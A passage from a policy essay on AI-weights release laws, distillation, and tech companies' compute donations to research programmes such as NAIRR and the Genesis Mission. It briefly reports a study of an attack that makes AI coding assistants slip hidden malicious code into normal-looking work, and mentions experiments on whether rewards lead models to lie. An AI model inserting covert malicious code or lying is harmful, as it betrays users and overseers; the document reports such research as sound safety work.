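Gold has a reasonable reply. Companies hurry partly because being first is profitable. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If a new public model earned its developer almost nothing, the developer would lose little by releasing it two months late. The law could therefore make the race for *public* models closer but less hurried. It would do much less to slow the race to build an internal system that can improve itself, where Bostrom's worry is most serious, because the winner would not have to share what it gained.

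Gold's law would also create a problem with dangerous models. A company would have to give up its filters and its power to cut off users, or withdraw the model from the public. A reckless company would publish the model, while a cautious one would withdraw it, and customers who had been using it harmlessly would lose access. Legislators could exempt models that were too dangerous to release, but somebody would have to test models and decide which ones were too dangerous. The frontier companies would probably help write those tests, which is the arrangement Gold wanted to avoid.

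### The dispute over distillation

Distillation already gives rivals something like a slower, less complete forced release. Amodei wants a crackdown on it, while Zuckerberg wants to protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". Artzi thinks that if the accusations are right, open developers are largely free-riding on the closed companies' spending. Anthropic agrees with the signatories of the July letter that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" are the right way to deal with the problem, so Amodei is closer to them than their quarrel suggests.

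People on different sides of this dispute should also expect Gold's law to have different effects. Suppose the law made American companies train less. If Chinese developers can stay close to the frontier only by copying American models, they would have less to copy, and both countries would slow down. If Chinese developers can advance by themselves, the law would slow mainly the American companies.

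The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation because of their timing and because distillation may not be effective enough. Moonshot says its own design and training methods made its use of computing 250% more efficient, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Distillation and the companies' own work could each explain part of the progress. In that case, American companies would probably lose their lead first, and progress in both countries would then depend more on China's own research and chips. In the meantime, Chinese companies could download complete American models, which would be far more useful to them than answers collected from a chatbot.

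Gold wants open weights because he expects them to slow frontier AI development, while Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories want them because they expect more innovation. Zuckerberg would probably reject Gold's aim, because he thinks any policy that delays American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

### One company or all of them

They can disagree partly because voluntary and compulsory release have different effects. Bostrom thinks one developer sharing more would probably speed up progress, because others could build on its work and still profit from their own. He allows for exceptions, since a generous developer might drive some commercial competitors out of research. He thinks a rule requiring all developers to share could speed up progress or slow it down, because it would spread ideas faster but could also reduce the money available for research.

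If Anthropic published Fable's weights and no other company followed, it would lose much of its income and with it the means to train a successor. OpenAI and Google could study Fable, copy what was useful and keep selling better closed models. They might have to lower their prices, but they would still have a strong reason to train the next model. The race would continue, and Anthropic, which had delayed one training run for safety, would have less influence over it. Amodei could therefore refuse to publish the weights and still be sincere about safety.

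A law requiring all American companies to release their models would mean that none of them had to go first. To slow the race worldwide, foreign companies would have to join too. The law would also need to ban licence fees, set a rule for internal models and make some provision for dangerous ones. Amodei would prove little about his sincerity by endorsing such a law today, because it has no obvious chance of passing soon and endorsing it would involve no sacrifice.

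A milder law might require companies to publish each model a year after first selling it. In the worked example, this would cost the developer nothing, because the model stops earning money after a year. The law therefore wouldn't slow the race, and it would still need an exception for models that remained dangerous. But customers would get a steady supply of fairly recent models, and they would no longer depend on Meta or Alibaba choosing to keep releasing theirs.

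## Whether donating compute to science would change anything

Free model weights, even recent ones, are of little use to a university without the chips to run them, so some critics think a sincere AI leader would also donate compute to science. Companies already donate compute, and their pledges grew quickly in 2026.

### The shortage

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used many more. Even with four of Nvidia's B300 chips, training GPT-5 would take more than 500 years.

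Even running the best open models is difficult. The most common chips in recent papers on language processing are A100-class, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 20 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave their number of chips used nine or more of any kind. Unsurprisingly, companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

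But many researchers need other things more. In an older survey by CSET, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, and the respondents most worried about compute were already using a lot of it. *The Role of Computing Resources* found that more computing power was associated with more citations, though some papers from institutions with little computing power were also widely cited. Donated compute would matter most to researchers whose experiments need large models, including many who study AI safety.

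### Who gives what

Most of the large gifts go to two federal programmes. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers American researchers and teachers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* describes the companies' first contributions. NSF later announced another contribution, from Voltage Park, a cloud company.

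The Energy Department leads the other programme, the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In July 2026 the department counted more than $800 million in commitments from partners (Department of Energy, 2026). In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 companies, a total that may include some of the July pledges. Wilkinson (2026) lists the largest contributions in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic's *Partnerships* and Google Cloud (2026) describe those two companies' own contributions.

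Some donors also deal with scientists directly. According to Paul's *Empowering Discovery* (2026), Jensen Huang's family foundation bought computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave to give to universities and nonprofits. Anthropic offers scientists subscriptions to Claude (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026).

| Donor and programme | Amount | Form | Who selects projects |
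|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, NAIRR | $20 million | Credits for its own cloud | NSF |
| Nvidia, NAIRR | $30 million | Mostly time on its own computing platform | NSF |
| OpenAI, NAIRR | Up to $1.25 million | Credits and accounts for its own models | NSF, within uses OpenAI specified |
| Voltage Park, NAIRR | 1 million chip-hours | Time on its own cloud | NSF |
| Nvidia, Genesis | $1 billion | AI tools and compute credits | Energy Department, for Genesis grants |
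| AMD, Genesis | $500 million | The same | The same |
| OpenAI, Genesis | $200 million | The same | The same |
| Anthropic, Genesis | $150 million over three years | The same | The same |
| Google, Genesis (July pledge) | $40 million | Credits for its own models and cloud | The same |
| Huang's foundation | $108.3 million | Time on CoreWeave's cloud | The foundation |
| Anthropic, for scientists | 10,000 subscriptions for a year, plus credits | Use of its own models | Anthropic, with some outside partners |

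Hardly any of the $2.4 billion is cash. Two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, account for well over half of it, so the frontier companies pledged only a minority. The frontier companies' pledges have still grown a great deal since 2024, when Anthropic's contribution to NAIRR was access to Claude for ten climate researchers.

### What Anthropic's pledge would buy

Anthropic's $150 million sounds enormous to a university. In one recent year, even a computing department that outspent 90% of its peers had research expenditures of only $45.5 million, according to Allen and Taufer. To compare the gift with what Anthropic spends on itself takes four assumptions:

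- Anthropic pays in equal parts, so $50 million a year.
- It spends half its revenue on compute. At August's annual rate of $65 billion, that is $32.5 billion a year.
- Renting one B300 costs $5 an hour, or $43,800 for a full year.
- All of the money goes on renting chips.

The gift would then equal about 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly compute spending and would rent about 1,140 chips for a year. The second assumption is the least certain. The share would be 0.31% if Anthropic spent a quarter of its revenue on compute and 0.08% if it spent all of it. At $3 per chip-hour, the money would rent about 1,900 chips for a year.

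By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Shared equally, Anthropic's gift would give each project just under four chips, about what a typical academic could already use. The whole $2.4 billion, spread over three years and spent entirely on chips, would give each project about 61.

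Credits also cost the donor less than their face value, and unused credits cost almost nothing. If Anthropic spends 40 cents (an invented figure) to provide a dollar's worth of Claude, its yearly gift costs it $20 million, or 0.06% of its compute spending.

Anthropic's gift to Genesis is too small a sacrifice to reveal much about its motives. The gift also brings goodwill from a government that buys Claude, and in the same month Anthropic offered government partners a 40% discount on several of its products. Its planned spending on evaluators is better evidence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, four times its yearly gift to Genesis, and would fund work that could embarrass the company.

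### Experiments outsiders could run

Whether donated compute helps safety depends on what the recipient may do with it. Credits for Claude buy more requests, but a researcher who uses them sees no more of the model than any other customer. OpenAI's first NAIRR gift was also in credits, worth up to $1 million, for research on safety, evaluations and social effects.

Time on general-purpose chips allows much more, because a researcher can load any open model and examine its internals. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes two projects that show the benefit. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their work still looked normal, and found a new kind of attack. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric uses NAIRR resources to let researchers around the country examine the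 internal computations of large models. Such a shared facility could be especially valuable, because one set of chips can serve hundreds of people who each need a big model for only an hour or two.

Outsiders could also train models to find out what causes a fault. For example, to learn whether a certain kind of reward leads a model to lie, a group could train one model with the reward and one without it, using 1% of GPT-5's training compute for each. On the same assumptions as before, each run would cost about $920,000, which few universities could afford. A year of Anthropic's gift would pay for 54 runs if it came as cash. The results might not hold for a model a hundred times larger, but the companies would know what to look for.

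Such experiments work best on models whose training data and code are public. NSF and Nvidia jointly support Ai2, a nonprofit that develops these fully open models, and Nvidia is contributing servers with B300 chips. NSF says that building and studying powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford.

However much compute outsiders had, they would still need permission or a law to study the companies' internal models, and most donated compute will not go to AI safety. NSF highlights three other NAIRR projects, on crop pests, cancer treatment and whether models can untie knots. These may do a lot of good, but they won't show whether Claude is honest. A donor that cared mainly about catastrophe would reserve part of its gift for safety research, as OpenAI did on a very small scale in 2024.

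### Faster science and faster AI

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* asks policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers. Several of its signatories would sell the extra compute.

Someone who wants AI development to slow down could object that more compute would speed it up. The objection is strongest for start-ups, since many of them would use the chips to build more capable models. It is weak for most other sciences, since a biologist who uses donated chips to study cervical cancer, for example, doesn't speed up the development of the next Claude.

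Academic AI research is harder to classify. Konwinski expects his proposed research commons to have less money than the frontier companies, and thinks this could lead to new safety techniques. But he also hopes for "breakthrough architectures", meaning better basic designs for models. If a university published a design that needed half as much compute, everyone could use it, and the companies with the most chips would probably gain the most. Anthropic's compute budget, for example, would rent about 740,000 B300s on the assumptions above. Konwinski's commons could therefore speed up the companies it was meant to balance.

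The amount of compute is a poor guide to this risk, because one good idea can matter more than thousands of chips. Funders would do better to judge each project by its purpose. They could subsidise work on detecting deception or defending against pathogens, and leave general methods for training stronger models to people who can already pay for them. The distinction would sometimes be hard to make, since a researcher who learns how a model reasons may also learn how to make it reason better.

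### What donors keep

A biologist who receives Claude credits has to spend them on Claude. She may write her software around it, teach her students to use it and then find it easier to pay than to switch when the credits run out. SecurityBrief observes that Google's Genesis pledge ties the support to Google's own products by offering credits, software and user accounts rather than cash. Anthropic's free subscriptions last one year, although the company intends to offer more of them.

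A donor also keeps control of a model that researchers use through its service. The donor can retire the version a study relied on, after which nobody can repeat the study. It can also limit what people use the model for, as Anthropic did with its abandoned policy on training competing models. Donated access lets more people use AI, but the donor can take back any power it gives them.

Servers are different because once Ai2 has Nvidia's machines, it can decide what to train on them, and Nvidia cannot easily withdraw them, though Ai2 will still depend on Nvidia for replacements. Cash would leave a recipient freest, since it could buy whichever chips or models suited the work. Huang's gift is in between, because researchers can run the models they like, but on a cloud that his foundation chose. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Foundation* reports that Nvidia also plans to give some recipients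 free engineering help, which would be useful and would also make them more familiar with Nvidia's systems.

Funding can influence findings as well as purchases. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did. Compute gifts may not have as strong an effect. Google, for example, has no stake in whether a beetle is eating a farmer's maize. But a researcher who uses Anthropic's credits to test Claude for deception knows that an unwelcome result might make the next grant harder to get, even if nobody at Anthropic intends to punish her.

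Companies may have more influence over which questions people study. In the language-processing papers, company involvement was associated with much greater computing power, even after the researchers allowed for the year, the conference and the topic. An academic who wants to work at a large scale therefore has a strong reason to find a corporate partner. The Genesis Mission required large teams seeking part of a $293 million fund to include a private partner, Wilkinson reports. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects the Energy Department initially chose, by GovCon Wire's count, but more companies than universities take part.

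### Public computing and compulsory gifts

A publicly owned computer would free researchers from depending on a company's goodwill, but public funding is still modest. In September, NSF created a permanent operations centre for NAIRR with $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). That is $7 million a year, mainly for coordinating machines owned by others and helping users. A separate NSF programme will spend $100 million on state and regional computing hubs. The companies' Genesis pledges are 24 times as large.

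Public support can disappear too. The award that pays for ACCESS, NSF's main system for sharing research computers, ends in 2027. In fiscal year 2025, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, though its total funding held steady. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting money from other research to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

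Governments also have their own purposes for compute. One goal of the Genesis Mission is to design weapons faster. Moving compute from Anthropic to the Energy Department would do little to reassure someone who fears that the state is too powerful. Public ownership does not guarantee equal access either, since researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the time on national systems between 2014 and 2023.

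Universities could jointly own more computers. *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026) reports that more than 14 universities in ten American states formed a consortium in October to build and share large computers. Klosowski suggests that institutions lend one another spare computing time, under agreements that specify what each gets in return. No single company or ministry could cut off such a network, but it would be far too small to train a frontier model.

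A law could instead require every developer with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in several state laws, to pay 1% of its compute spending into an independent research fund. On the assumptions above, Anthropic would pay $325 million a year, which is six and a half times its voluntary gift and enough to rent about 7,400 chips. It could not withdraw the money when it disliked a finding, and scientists could spend it on rival or open models. Companies would have to pay in cash, because if they could pay in credits, they would value them at full price and tie scientists to their own products.

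Such a levy would barely slow a frontier company, and paying it would not show whether its leaders were sincere. It would also do little for safety unless the fund set aside money for that purpose. If the same law let the fund's researchers test internal models on the companies' premises, they could run some of the experiments they cannot run with chips alone.
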